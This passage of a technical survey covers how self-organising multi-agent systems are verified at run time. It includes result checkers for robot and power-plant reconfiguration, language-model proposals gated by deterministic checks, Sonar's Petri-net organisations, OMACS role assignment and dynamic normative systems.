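This saves work because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Finding a factor of a large number can take a long time, but a single division shows whether a proposed factor is right. Similarly, nobody knows a method that always assigns tasks quickly under arbitrary constraints, but checking a finished assignment takes only a few simple loops.

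Fischer and colleagues demonstrate this on a more general kind of production system, in which agents have roles that specify what they do with each resource. One constraint is that an agent's roles may use only capabilities the agent has. The checker goes through each agent's roles and looks for every capability they use in that agent's list. The group used KIV to prove that this procedure always terminates and that it returns "correct" exactly when the constraint holds. The proof needed five lemmas averaging 25 steps each, and KIV carried out 77 percent of it automatically. The full checker runs one such procedure for each constraint and blocks the assignment if any of them fails.

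Fischer and colleagues verified the procedure in a formal language and then derived the running system's Java program from it. The two versions look almost the same, so a mistake in the derivation is unlikely, but the proof covers only the formal version.

In the terms of norm implementation, a result checker regiments the invariant. It does for assignments what AMELI's governors do for messages.

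### One broken drill

Suppose robot 1 drills, robot 2 inserts and robot 3 tightens when robot 1's drill breaks. Robot 1's list of available tools shrinks to the inserting and tightening tools. Coverage still holds, because the drill is still robot 1's assigned tool, but availability does not. The observer detects this, the robots stop, and a genetic algorithm starts looking for a new assignment. Here are three proposals it might make:

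| Proposal | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Coverage | Availability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Insert | Insert | Tighten | Broken, nobody drills | Holds | Blocked |
| B | Drill | Tighten | Insert | Holds | Broken, robot 1 has no drill | Blocked |
| C | Tighten | Insert | Drill | Holds | Holds | Passed |

Proposal C is the swap that Güdemann and colleagues describe. The controller assigns the new tools and releases the robots, and production resumes. In the full version of the cell, the invariant also requires the carts to have correct routes.

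The controller's next step after a blocked proposal depends on the algorithm. A genetic algorithm involves chance, so the controller can run it again. A deterministic algorithm would return the same wrong answer, so the controller has to add a constraint that forbids this answer or use a different algorithm. The checker can also report which constraints failed and for how many agents, which helps a genetic algorithm rate its candidates.

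The checker does not measure how good a valid assignment is. Three other assignments would also have passed, and some of them might produce more workpieces per hour. The algorithm chooses among the valid assignments, and a poor choice costs the operator money, but the system still processes workpieces correctly.

The result also depends on accurate information about the tools. If a drill breaks and no sensor detects it, the robot's list still includes the drill, and the invariant appears to hold.

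### No drills left

If the drills of robots 2 and 3 also break while a workpiece in the cell has drilling on its task list, no valid assignment exists. Any assignment that includes drilling violates availability, and any that omits it violates coverage. The checker would block all 27 assignments, so the robots stay in their quiescent state. Correct processing still holds, because no workpiece goes through the steps in the wrong order or leaves the cell unfinished, but the cell produces nothing. It is safe but not operable, like the warehouse without a marshal. Production can resume only if someone repairs a drill and the controller tries again.

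The invariant, as worded, stops the cell earlier than necessary. Coverage refers to a workpiece's whole task, so even a workpiece that already has its hole requires some robot to have a drill. If the invariant covered only the remaining steps, the robots could finish these workpieces, provided that no new ones came in. Güdemann and colleagues call keeping part of a system's function in this way *graceful degradation*, and the system will do it only if the designer has included it in the invariant.

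The approach proves safety but not liveness. The guarantee applies only when the controller releases a robot, so a controller that never found an assignment and never released a robot would also satisfy it, even with two good drills left in the cell.

The group had formulated the missing liveness property in earlier papers:

G (¬INV → F (INV ∨ Θ))

Under the liveness requirement, whenever the invariant fails, the system must eventually restore it or Θ must become true. The strength of this requirement depends on what Θ means. If Θ means "no valid assignment exists", the algorithm must find an assignment whenever one exists. But an algorithm that gives up immediately also meets the requirement if Θ means "the algorithm has found no solution". The proofs in the 2010 paper by Nafz and colleagues leave out the liveness requirement and use only the safety part of the specification.

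In 2013, Nafz and colleagues gave two reasons for this restriction. First, a result checker examines finished results, so it cannot show that the algorithm will ever produce one. Second, failures can happen at any time and each uses up redundancy, so nobody can guarantee progress without assuming something about how often failures occur. They therefore treated liveness as a matter of quality. They also considered safety properties, which protect "life and limb", the most interesting ones for such systems.

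In a cell this small, a controller could solve the problem with the algorithm by trying all 27 assignments in turn. It would always finish, and would find a valid assignment whenever one existed. If at most two drills ever broke and nothing else did, the controller could always restore the invariant. With 30 robots, there would be 3³⁰ ≈ 206 trillion assignments, so the controller would need a more efficient method that was proven to terminate. The problem with failures remains at any size, because no algorithm can assign a working drill when none is left.

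Güdemann and colleagues proved a conditional liveness property for their three-robot cell. As long as a correct configuration is possible, every workpiece eventually goes through all three tools. They assumed that every reorganisation produces a correct configuration if one exists, and did not model a particular algorithm. An operator can therefore have a proof of safety for any number of robots, but a proof of liveness only for three robots with an ideal controller.

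### Power plants that cannot stop

A standstill is acceptable in a cell that makes screw joints because the work can be finished later, but electricity consumers need a continuous supply. Nafz and colleagues' second case is the *autonomous virtual power plant*, a program that controls a group of small generators such as biogas plants, solar plants and river power stations. It must match their combined output to demand, because an imbalance changes the grid's frequency and can damage equipment or cause a power cut.

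The virtual power plant acts as the observer/controller, and the generators are the agents. Instead of tools, it assigns each generator a schedule, which specifies a target output for each of the coming time steps. A genetic algorithm or a similar search method calculates the schedules from forecasts of demand and weather. The invariant has five conditions, where v is the most a generator can change its output in one step:

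- Each target is either zero or within the generator's limits: target = 0 or min ≤ target ≤ max.
- The schedule never changes faster than the generator can: |target(t + 1) − target(t)| ≤ v.
- The generator currently produces about as much as planned: target(now) ≈ actual.
- The generator can reach its next target from its actual output: |target(now + 1) − actual| ≤ v.
- The target of a solar or wind plant is close to its forecast: target(t) ≈ forecast(t).

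A cloud over a solar plant or a breakdown at a biogas plant breaks one of these conditions, and the virtual power plant calculates new schedules. In this system, the quiescent state means that each generator keeps running on its old schedule until the new one is complete, and does not end the reorganisation by itself. The rest of the method, including the six obligations, stays the same.

The property to prove is *grid stability*, which Nafz and colleagues define as:

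total target output now ≈ sum of the generators' actual outputs

They conclude that this holds for any finite number of generators, once the verifier has shown that each type of generator and the virtual power plant meet their specifications. The system must also have enough power available to cover demand. The formula compares production with the plan, not with actual consumption, so meeting the plan covers actual demand only if the forecast was good enough. Generators correct small errors automatically by adjusting their output to current data.

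The five conditions do not require the schedules to add up to the forecast demand. Nafz and colleagues state this equality when they define the schedules, but do not repeat it in the invariant. A result checker built from the five conditions alone could therefore accept schedules that provide too little power, so it should also test the total.

The assumption that enough power is available has to cover speed as well as capacity. Suppose two biogas plants produce 50 and 30 kilowatts and a solar plant produces 20, which together meet a demand of 100. A cloud then cuts the solar output to zero. The biogas plants have plenty of spare capacity, but each can change its output by only 5 kilowatts per step:

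| Time | First biogas plant | Second biogas plant | Solar plant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cloud | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Cloud arrives | 50 | 30 | 0 | 80 |
| One step later | 55 | 35 | 0 | 90 |
| Two steps later | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 |

No valid schedule can close the gap in a single step, so something else, such as a battery or another generator, has to cover the shortfall in the meantime. Nafz and colleagues mention that a more detailed model would let the virtual power plant disconnect some consumers when power runs short.

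The production cell can always avoid incorrect processing by stopping. Grid stability is also a safety property, since a blackout is a definite event, but the generators cannot preserve it by stopping. It requires them to do their job of producing power at every moment. The proof therefore has to address whether a solution exists, and it does so by explicitly assuming that there is enough power. Both systems need spare resources to stay operable, and the method does not provide them.

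### Testing the algorithm too

A result checker protects the system from a bad algorithm but can also hide how bad the algorithm is. If nine out of ten proposals are invalid, the robots remain safe but stand still for a long time. The group later developed a way to find such faults before the system goes into use. *An Approach for Isolated Testing of Self-Organization Algorithms* (Eberhardinger, Anders and colleagues, 2016) tests the algorithms that sort power plants into groups.

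A tester normally compares a program's output with the right answer. Testers can't list the right answers for these algorithms in advance, because the answers depend on the weather and on the state of every plant. Eberhardinger and colleagues instead check each output against the corridor. An output passes if it satisfies all the constraints, such as the minimum and maximum number of plants in a group. The testing software can then generate situations according to how likely they are in practice and evaluate every result automatically.

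They test each algorithm in isolation, in a simulated environment, because other parts of the system can mask its mistakes. For example, the plants might compensate for a poor grouping by constantly adjusting their output, so the system would keep running, but at an unnecessary cost. In their evaluation, the method found various kinds of faults they had deliberately put into two algorithms.

Testing covers only a sample of situations, so it cannot replace the proof about the result checker. The framework also did not yet test whether the observer detects every constraint violation, and an undetected violation never starts a reorganisation.

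### Language models as the source of proposals

Result checking works regardless of where a proposal comes from, so a language model can replace the genetic algorithm. Several recent systems work in a similar way. Lim and Kovalenko (2025), in *Dynamic Task Adaptation for Multi-Robot Manufacturing Systems with Large Language Models*, set up two real robot arms in neighbouring work areas and simulated the failure of one. The language model GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed, had to work out which of the failed arm's tasks the other arm could take over. The working arm could reach only one of the failed arm's two machines.

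A program checked each proposal against constraints such as reach and camera coverage, and sent an error message back to the model if it found a problem. The first proposal was valid in 12 of 20 trials, and the other eight trials succeeded after up to four retries. The invalid proposals often sent parts to places the arm could not reach. Adaptation took 19 seconds on average.

The guarantee is weaker than in the production cell. Lim and Kovalenko did not prove their checker correct, and they consider it impractical to define every constraint explicitly. A checker blocks only mistakes that someone anticipated. The same is true of an invariant, but a complete one is easier to write for three robots with three tools than for an open factory floor.

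In *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove what their check on plan changes preserves. A language model, an optimiser or a simple rule can propose a change to the robots' plan, but the change takes effect only if it passes a deterministic check of task order, robot capabilities, battery energy, timing and shared resources. If no proposal passes, the system makes no new commitment in that round. The proof assumes that the system's records never show conditions as better than they are, so it does not cover cases like the undetected broken drill. Tang and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the mission will eventually be completed, a limit their system shares with the Restore Invariant Approach.

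Determining whether a robot will reach its destination requires a stronger check than an invariant on the current state. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) have language models write short lists of rules for controlling a system, such as a robot on a map where moves sometimes go sideways. Before each run, the model checker PRISM calculates how well the rules would work on that map. The system uses them only if they meet every requirement, such as reaching each goal with a probability of at least 0.8. In one example, a list achieved 0.793 on one requirement, so the system rejected it and had the model write a new one, which achieved 0.822.

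Each accepted list therefore comes with a guarantee of progress, although only a probabilistic one. The check takes much more computation than a few loops over a table of tools, because PRISM has to analyse a model of the whole run. Checking an existing list was still 15 to 103 times faster than calculating a new strategy for each map.

On maps that the language models had not seen, about 90 percent of runs could start with a verified list. The system postpones the other runs by default, just as the production cell stops when it has no valid assignment. The designer can instead have PRISM calculate a strategy for that one case, which it finds whenever one exists. This fallback works for two of the three test problems, a version of Pac-Man and the scheduling of Mars rovers. It does not work for the robot on the map, because PRISM can export such a strategy only for a single objective, and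 the robot has to meet several at once.

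## Organisations that change their own structure

The controller of the production cell can give a robot a different tool, but it cannot create a new kind of task or change who passes work to whom. Sonar, a model of organisations developed at the University of Hamburg, lets agents do both. It came out of a project in which sociologists and computer scientists modelled self-organisation in schools and universities, as Köhler, Langer and colleagues (2007) describe in *Socionic Multi-Agent Systems Based on Reflexive Petri Nets*. A Sonar organisation is a diagram called a Petri net, and agents reorganise by adding or deleting parts of it.

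### Petri nets

A *Petri net* has two kinds of nodes. *Places* hold *tokens*, which represent resources or conditions, and *transitions* represent actions. A transition can *fire* when every place with an arrow to that transition holds a token. Firing removes one token from each of these places and adds one to each place that the transition has an arrow to.

A warehouse with one cart and two jobs needs three places. The transition "take" removes a waiting job and a free cart, and adds a job under way. The transition "deliver" removes the job under way and frees the cart.

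| | Jobs waiting | Free carts | Jobs under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| After "take" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After "deliver" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After "take" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After "deliver" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns always add up to one, because each transition takes one token from this pair of places and puts one back. This invariant proves that the cart never has two jobs at once, however many are waiting. But a transition that can fire does not have to, so the net does not guarantee that the cart ever takes a job.

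### Tasks, positions and teams

In Sonar, a place is a task for a particular agent, namely to fill one or more roles in an interaction protocol. A token in the place means that the task is waiting. Capra, Köhler-Bußmeier and colleagues describe four types of transition in *Petri Nets as Run-Time Models for Self-Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024):

| Transition | What happens to the task |
|---|---|
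| Delegate | It passes to another agent. |
| Split | A task with several roles becomes one task per role. |
| Refine | A more detailed protocol with equivalent behaviour replaces the original one. |
| Assign execution | The agent commits itself to the work, and the token disappears. |

In their standard example, a broker receives a task that needs a producer and a consumer, splits it, and delegates the two roles. The producer's role can go to a single firm or to a "virtual firm", which refines it into two smaller roles for two other firms. Each task belongs to one agent, so only that agent decides which of the available transitions to use. These decisions determine the *team*, which consists of the agents that end up with work and those that passed it on.

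The team then has to agree on a plan. In *Sonar/Oredi* (Köhler-Bußmeier and Deliu, 2010), the agents assigned the work first make partial plans for their own roles. The agents that delegated the work then negotiate to combine these plans, level by level, until the whole team has one plan. Each agent then receives its part, and the protocol starts.

Every position in the organisation has its own program, the *position agent*, which represents the position and supervises its rules. A separate *member agent*, such as a machine, does the work. The designer can choose how strictly the rules apply. The rules can be recommendations, they can affect a member's reputation, or the system can block violations, which is called regimentation.

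### Can every task find a team?

Köhler-Bußmeier and Deliu call an organisation *processible* if, whatever tasks are waiting, the agents can still empty the net. Testing this directly would take forever, because any number of tasks may be waiting. They reduce the test to two conditions on the diagram:

1. A path leads to every place from a task that comes from outside.
2. A path leads from every place to a transition that assigns execution.

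A program can check both with a simple search along the arrows. This takes much less computation than model checking, and the result holds for any number of tasks.

The result also shows only that the agents *can* empty the net. Two agents could still delegate a task back and forth forever, like the carts with low batteries. An empty net means only that some agent has accepted each piece of work, and the work may never get done. The check also doesn't detect unfilled positions, because the net contains the positions but not their members, so the warehouse without a marshal could pass.

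### Adding and deleting transitions

Agents change the organisation with two basic operations, which Köhler-Bußmeier (2012) defines in *MULAN4SONAR*. P is the set of places, T is the set of transitions, and •t is the set of places from which transition t takes tokens.

- *Add t* is defined if t ∉ T and •t ⊆ P. It adds t, its arrows and any new places they lead to.
- *Delete t* is defined if t ∈ T. It removes t, its arrows and the places they lead to.

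If the condition fails, the operation is undefined and the agents cannot carry it out.

In the worked example, agent O3 executes a task itself, and the organisation's goal is to move this work to agent O4. This takes three steps: add a delegation from O3 to O4, add an execution for O4, and delete O3's execution. Köhler-Bußmeier finds that the agents can apply these steps in this order.

Other orders can fail. If O4 has no place for this task yet, only the delegation creates one. An execution for O4 has nothing to take a token from until then, so adding it first is undefined. This rules out three of the six possible orders. The other three all lead to the same organisation, but they differ along the way:

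| Order | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add delegation, add execution, delete execution | Only O3 can execute | O3 and O4 can execute | Only O4 can execute |
| Add delegation, delete execution, add execution | Only O3 can execute | Nobody can execute | Only O4 can execute |
| Delete execution, add delegation, add execution | Nobody can execute | Nobody can execute | Only O4 can execute |

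Only the first order keeps the work going throughout. Even then, any task O3 delegates after step 1 would have to wait at O4 until step 2. The conditions on the operations prevent meaningless steps but not a temporary standstill.

Deleting is riskier than adding. The definition allows the organisation to later delete the delegation from O3 to O4, which also removes O4's place, although O4's execution still needs it. The operations are also defined without reference to tokens, so they do not determine what happens to a task waiting in a place when it is deleted. The same problem arises for the three carts waiting for clearance when the warehouse abolishes the marshal's role.

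### What survives a change

Köhler-Bußmeier uses a second Petri net, the *meta-organisation*, to ensure that every step in a plan is defined. Its tokens record which transitions the organisation currently has, and its own transitions add or delete them. He links this net to the protocol in which the team plans the change, so the team can include a step only if it is possible at that point. Any plan the team agrees on is therefore applicable, at least if no other team changes the same part of the organisation in the meantime.

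Capra and colleagues also state that transformations keep an organisation well-formed, which means, among other things, that at least one team can handle each task. The worked example shows that this cannot hold for every step, since two of the three possible orders temporarily leave nobody able to execute the task. It could hold for complete transformations, but Capra and colleagues leave the exact specification of transformations for future work. Until then, it makes sense to repeat the two path searches after every change, which takes very little computation.

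Other requirements depend on the application. For example, an organisation might need at least two firms that can produce each part. Köhler-Bußmeier calls such a requirement a *policy*. The meta-organisation *enforces* a policy if every organisation the agents can reach satisfies it. A model checker can test this if the sets of agents and protocols are finite, but in almost all cases the policy is not enforced, because it may fail halfway through a change.

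He therefore defines a weaker property, *stability*. A policy is stable if the agents can always get from the current organisation to one that satisfies it. Since the agents can undo any change, this would be trivially true if deletions were allowed, so the test excludes them. Transitions can then only accumulate, and the result depends on the organisation that has every transition the agents could add. The policy about two firms may well pass this test. A policy that forbids firms to inspect their own products fails if the agents could add such an inspection, even if they could also delete it.

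The number of possible organisations limits these checks. For a single role in one protocol, n agents have n(n − 1) possible delegations and n possible executions, or n² transitions in total. Each can be present or absent, which gives up to 2^(n²) organisations:

| Agents | Possible transitions | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 512 |
| 5 | 25 | 33,554,432 |
| 10 | 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

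Not all of these are reachable, because an execution needs a task, but their number grows much faster than in the warehouse with fixed roles. A new agent or protocol also enlarges the meta-organisation, so the verifier has to check the policies again.

### A loop of monitoring and change

Agents also need a reason to reorganise. Sonar uses a common pattern called MAPE (monitor, analyse, plan, execute):

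1. *Monitor.* The position agents collect data on the system's performance, such as production time or energy use.
2. *Analyse.* Rules of the form "if this happens, create that task" determine whether the organisation needs to change.
3. *Plan.* A team forms and considers possible changes. It tests them on a *digital twin*, a simplified simulation of the whole system, and compares the benefits with the number of steps required.
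4. *Execute.* The team carries out the change through a protocol whose actions add and delete transitions.

Reorganising is a task like any other, with a team and a negotiated plan. Each position agent changes only its own part of the net, so no agent can rewrite another's duties by itself. If a change improves some measures and worsens others, the agents negotiate how much each measure counts.

The data also feeds a slower loop that uses *process mining*, a family of methods that use event logs to reconstruct how work actually proceeds. If the logs show that the designer's assumptions about the environment were wrong, the system can be *reconfigured*, for example with stricter enforcement, without changing the organisation. If the work no longer matches the organisation itself, the organisation can be completely redesigned. For example, if one firm regularly passes orders to another without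 an official delegation, the redesign could add one.

Capra and colleagues want mining to bring the model closer to the observed behaviour, because agents may have good reasons for what they do. Mining could also turn a common violation into an official rule, so someone has to decide which deviations should be adopted. The paper presents mining as part of a vision for Sonar, but the experiment doesn't include it.

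### Two agents that cannot coordinate

The experiment in the 2024 paper is a game in which two agents each choose option a or b. If both choose a, the first agent gets 3 points and the second gets 1. If both choose b, the first gets 1 and the second gets 3. If they choose differently, neither gets any points.

Without coordination, each agent chooses its favourite option 75 percent of the time. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. They match in 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5 percent of games and earn 0.375 × 4 = 1.5 points on average. Perfect coordination would earn 4 points, so the *price of anarchy*, the ratio of the coordinated score to the uncoordinated one, is 4 / 1.5 ≈ 2.67.

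The organisation responds by removing option b for the second agent. It creates a new version of the protocol and adds the transitions needed to form a team for it. As in the worked example, each delegation has to come before the execution that depends on it. Capra and colleagues put the cost at eight steps. They simulated 100 games before the change and 100 after it:

| Outcome | Before | After | Expected after |
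|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose a | 20% | 78% | 75% |
| Different choices | 62% | 22% | 25% |
| Both choose b | 18% | 0% | 0% |

The expected total rises to 0.75 × 4 = 3 points, and the price of anarchy falls to 1.33. Capra and colleagues ran the simulation only once and give no error ranges, but the results are close to the calculated values.

Only the first agent benefits. Its expected score rises from 0.75 to 2.25 points, while the second agent's stays at 0.75, although it has lost its freedom to choose. An agent in that position has little reason to agree to the change. This problem does not appear in the experiment's results because the price of anarchy is the only measure used.

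Capra and colleagues also calculate that the total falls to 0.25 × 4 = 1 point if the organisation removes option a for the second agent instead, so they warn against enforcing coordination without considering the effects. But this result assumes that the first agent keeps choosing a 75 percent of the time, even though its partner now always chooses b. If the first agent adapted, it would switch to b and the total would rise to 4. The digital twin can therefore reject a good change if it does not predict how agents will respond.

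The organisation introduces the new protocol with a "refine" transition, which is supposed to preserve behaviour, but removing an option changes what the second agent can do. Unless the definition of equivalence ignores that choice, results about the old protocol may not hold for the new one, and a verifier has to check them again.

### When the organisation is out of date

Köhler-Bußmeier and Rölke study the balance between the organisation and its members in *Design and Run-Time Analysis of Self-Adaption for Multi-Agent Organisations* (2024). Their digital twin calculates the probability of each choice as:

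p = c × p(organisation) + (1 − c) × p(member)

The parameter c sets how far members obey the organisation, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Two members produce goods a and b over 4,000 steps, and the best mix changes every 500 steps. When the organisation's rules are right, a higher c gives better results. In a simple case, members that learn the rules quickly can make up for a low c, but when members have to coordinate, learning from the environment alone does not replace the organisation.

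In the last scenario, the organisation's rules are out of date. For half of the time, the best share of good a is either 20 or 80 percent, but the organisation demands 0 percent. These are some of the total losses, where lower is better:

| Organisation's influence c | Members do not adopt the rules | Members adopt them quickly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,319 | 7,687 |
| 0.3 | 2,704 | 7,653 |
| 0.5 | 1,113 | 8,813 |
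| 0.6 | 227 | 8,813 |
| 0.7 | 335 | 9,071 |
| 0.9 | 4,924 | 9,858 |

Members that adopt the outdated rules do badly at every level of influence. For the others, c = 0.6 looks like a sensible compromise partly by coincidence. On their own, the two members would choose good a about 80 and 27 percent of the time, an average of 53.5 percent. Mixed with the organisation's 0 percent, this gives 0.4 × 53.5 ≈ 21 percent, close to the target of 20. A designer cannot assume that 0.6 would work elsewhere, because it works here only when the members' average, which is too high, offsets the organisation's value, which is too low.

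The experiment changes which existing teams the organisation selects, but not the net itself. Köhler-Bußmeier and Rölke describe structural adaptation as ongoing work. A year earlier, *Defining adaption measures for organisational multi-agent systems* (Köhler-Bußmeier and Sudeikat, 2023) proposed ways to measure an organisation's adaptability from its static description and the probabilities of different changes.

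### Reassigning roles by capability

Many failures do not require a new structure. In DeLoach's *OMACS a Framework for Adaptive, Complex Systems* (2009), the designer specifies the goals, the roles that can achieve them and the capabilities each role requires. The system then changes only which agent plays which role for which goal. OMACS (Organization Model for Adaptive Computational Systems) rates each possible assignment from 0 to 1:

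potential(agent, role, goal) = achieves(role, goal) × capable(agent, role)

The first factor is how well the role serves the goal. The second factor is, by default, the average quality of the agent's capabilities that the role requires, or 0 if the agent lacks any of them. For example, detecting chemicals requires six capabilities. A robot with five perfect ones and a chemical sensor of quality 0.5 scores 5.5 / 6 ≈ 0.917, so the job goes to a specialist that scores 1.

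DeLoach describes five simulated robots that each search one area for weapons. When one robot's sonar fails, its score for searching drops to 0, and it reports the failure. The system gives the failed robot's area to another robot, which then has two to search. If a rule allowed each robot only one role at a time, no robot could take over that area until one was free.

DeLoach distinguishes *law policies*, which the system may never break, from *guidance policies*, which it may break only when it cannot reach its goal otherwise. Suppose 60 reviews are needed and ten reviewers may each review at most five papers. If the limit is a law policy, the system stops after 50 reviews, whereas a guidance policy lets reviewers exceed the limit to complete the other ten. A guidance policy keeps the system operable by relaxing a strict safety property, so it is unsuitable for a rule that prevents collisions.

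DeLoach's optimal algorithm tries every possible assignment, which would take too long in a large production cell. He considers it impractical for real systems and generally uses faster algorithms tailored to the application. He also says that developers cannot test every configuration, and suggests using model checking to estimate how flexible a design is.

OMACS gives its agents less freedom than Sonar does, because they must accept the roles they are given and try to play them. But the goals, roles and required capabilities stay fixed, so a verifier can examine them before the system runs. If no agent has a required capability, OMACS cannot divide the work another way. A Sonar team could add a refinement that splits the role between two agents, if a suitable protocol exists.

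### Switching between prepared organisations

The Hamburg group has proposed a more cautious approach. In *Organisational Mode Switching for Controlled Run-Time Adaptation in Industrial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Köhler-Bußmeier, Sudeikat and Wellershaus argue that letting agents plan their own reorganisation causes a "loss of control" over the system's behaviour. Searching for the best organisation at run time also takes a lot of computation. They suggest that designers prepare a small set of organisations, called *modes*, and specify when the system may switch between them.

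Their example is a group of households that produce and use electricity. In green mode, they trade freely. One household runs short of power, but its neighbours charge their batteries instead of selling to it, so it has to buy from outside at a higher price. The system then switches to yellow mode, where some producers take on a role that obliges them to offer a minimum amount of electricity within the group. Red mode allows stronger intervention, such as taking over decisions about production. The agents keep some freedom even in yellow mode, because the rules may require one of them to change its role without specifying which.

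A verifier can analyse each mode separately, which avoids having to analyse the enormous number of organisations that free planning allows. It must also check the switches between modes, because two sound modes could alternate endlessly if yellow mode removes the shortage that triggered it and green mode brings the shortage back. This check must also cover any sale that the agents agreed on in green mode but have not completed when yellow mode begins.

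None of this work shows that Sonar's guarantees hold in a large system. The two experiments from 2024 have two member agents each. Köhler-Bußmeier and colleagues present mode switching as a concept, and their simulation of power grids is still in development. Dellen, Köhler-Bußmeier and colleagues extend the approach to language models in *LAMAS* (2026), an architecture in which these models can serve as member agents while position agents supervise the rules. They plan to let the system learn better structures by trial and error, but say that how to do this effectively with language-model agents is an open research question.

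## Changing norms and sanctions while the system runs

Sonar's agents change who passes work to whom. A system can also keep its structure and change what its rules require or how heavily it punishes violations. A designer can use RNS to specify who may change a norm, but not to determine the effects of the change. The guarantees a designer can give after a change depend largely on assumptions about the agents' willingness to obey.

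### Passing on an obligation

McCallum, Vasconcelos and Norman (2006), in *Verification and Analysis of Organisational Change*, assume that agents want to do their duty, and test whether they still can after the organisation changes. For example, an engineer can ask what would happen if an agent took on another role or temporarily gave a responsibility to another agent.

Their chapter in *Coordination, Organizations, Institutions, and Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Boissier, Padget and colleagues, 2006) describes a role by two lists of duties. The role-holder always has the *obligations*, but takes on the *influences* only when the holder of a suitable role asks it to. Each duty specifies an action, the times at which it applies and the roles that can demand it. Actions have a duration and can consist of smaller actions.

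In their example, a lecturer has four obligations to the course coordinator:

| Obligation | Time |
|---|---|
| Write the assessment | w > 0 |
| Issue it to the students | w < x < y − 2000 |
| Collect it | y < z |
| Mark it | z = 5000 |

The shared variables put the tasks in order and give students more than 2,000 units of time. If times are whole numbers and the tasks take no time, the lecturer must write the work by 2,997, issue it by 2,998 and collect it by 4,999.

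Suppose the department gives the lecturer another duty that takes up all their time until 3,200. The lecturer can no longer write or issue the assessment in time, so someone else must. The model allows this only if another role, such as tutor, has both tasks among its influences and the lecturer is entitled to ask. If tutors accept such requests only for times before 2,500, the tutor's new duty must satisfy both that limit and the original time condition, so 0 < w < 2,500.

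The agents' attitudes determine whether the lecturer asks and whether the tutor agrees. A *keen* agent delegates only what it cannot fit into its own schedule, while a *lazy* one delegates as much as possible. A *cautious* agent accepts only work that it can do itself, while a *bold* one also accepts work that it expects to pass on. If the tutor refuses, the lecturer can ask someone else or delegate parts of the task separately.

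The tool works through these possibilities as follows:

1. It generates rules for every permitted delegation from the roles, the agents and their attitudes.
2. It applies the rules repeatedly and records each request and its result, so that no agent gets the same request twice.
3. A constraint solver looks for a set of schedules, one per agent, in which every agent fulfils its obligations.
4. If no such set exists, the organisation is not viable with these agents.

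The engineer can then try other agents or attitudes, but still has to change the roles by hand, because there are too many alternatives to search. For example, the engineer might let a colleague take over an absent lecturer's teaching but not the marking.

A positive result shows that the agents *can* meet all their obligations, but not that they will, much like Sonar's test of whether they can empty the net. The model has no sanctions and no agents that prefer to break a norm. Its conditions refer only to time on a shared clock, so an event such as a cart breakdown cannot trigger an obligation. McCallum and colleagues illustrate the method but report no experiments with it. They later developed the approach into a model called MOChA. *Organisational change through influence* (McCallum, Vasconcelos and Norman, 2008) presents MOChA as a way to study how robust an organisation is to changes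 in its structure, behaviour and population.

*Towards formal semantics for reorganization* (Dignum and Dignum, 2006) uses logic to distinguish being responsible for a result from achieving it. An agent that is responsible for a result either tries to achieve it or tries to make another agent responsible. The attempt is certain to succeed only if the agent controls everything that can happen next. In the paper's example, agent a is responsible for achieving either both p and q, or r. Agent b can achieve p, agent d can achieve q, and a and c can achieve r together. If b leaves, the organisation loses the first option but can still reach its objective through r. The logic can show that a and c are still able to achieve r after the change, but not that they will do so.

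### Norms with a memory

Most formal models of norms give the same answer whenever the same situation recurs. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, call these systems static and show that some objectives are out of their reach. Their alternative is a *dynamic normative system*, whose rules can depend on what has happened before. It has four parts:

- Q is a set of *normative states*, such as peacetime rules and wartime rules.
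- δₙ(s, q) is the set of joint actions that the norms forbid when the environment is in state s and the norms are in state q.
- δᵤ(q, s) is the next normative state.
- q₀ is the normative state at the start.

A static system is the special case with only one normative state. In either kind, the norms may never forbid every available joint action.

In the paper's example, producers supply goods to consumers, which need them again and again. The simplest case has one producer, which makes one item at a time, and two consumers. When both are waiting, a static system has only three options:

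| Norm when both consumers are waiting | Result |
|---|---|
| The producer must not serve consumer 1 | Consumer 1 never gets an item |
| The producer must not serve consumer 2 | Consumer 2 never gets an item |
| No restriction | The producer may serve the same consumer every time |

The designer has two objectives for every request:

- AG (request → EF satisfied): it always remains possible to satisfy the request.
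- AG (request → AF satisfied): the request is certain to be satisfied eventually.

Both bans violate the first objective. Without a restriction, the producer can satisfy either consumer but does not have to, so the second objective fails.

A second normative state solves the problem by letting the norm require the producer to alternate between consumer 1 and consumer 2. Huang and colleagues find that this meets both objectives, as does a queue that serves consumers in the order of their requests. In the warehouse, a marshal could similarly alternate between carts at the two ends of a narrow aisle.

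Their definition of turn-taking needs a small change for larger systems. It forbids a producer from taking any action that leaves out the consumer whose turn it is, even if that consumer has not requested anything. Taken literally, this could halt the producer, so a working version has to skip consumers that are not waiting. The queue avoids the problem because it contains only consumers that have made a request.

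These guarantees do not depend on agents choosing to comply, because Huang and colleagues treat norms as hard constraints (regimentation).

### The cost of finding norms automatically

*Norm synthesis* is the problem of deciding whether any set of norms would make a system meet a given objective. *Norm recognition* is the problem of deciding whether a new agent can work out which norms are in force. Computer scientists sort such problems into classes by how much time or memory is needed to solve them as the input grows. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class.

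| Problem | Class | Meaning for a designer |
|---|---|---|
| Do suitable static norms exist? | NP-complete | A tool can check proposed norms quickly, but no known method finds them quickly in every case. |
| Do suitable dynamic norms exist? | EXPTIME-complete | In the worst case, the time grows exponentially, and no cleverer method can avoid this. |
| Will a new agent recognise the norms whatever it does? | PTIME | The time grows moderately, so the test can be routine. |
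| Can a new agent recognise the norms if it acts cleverly? | PSPACE-complete | Moderate memory is enough, but known methods may take exponential time. |

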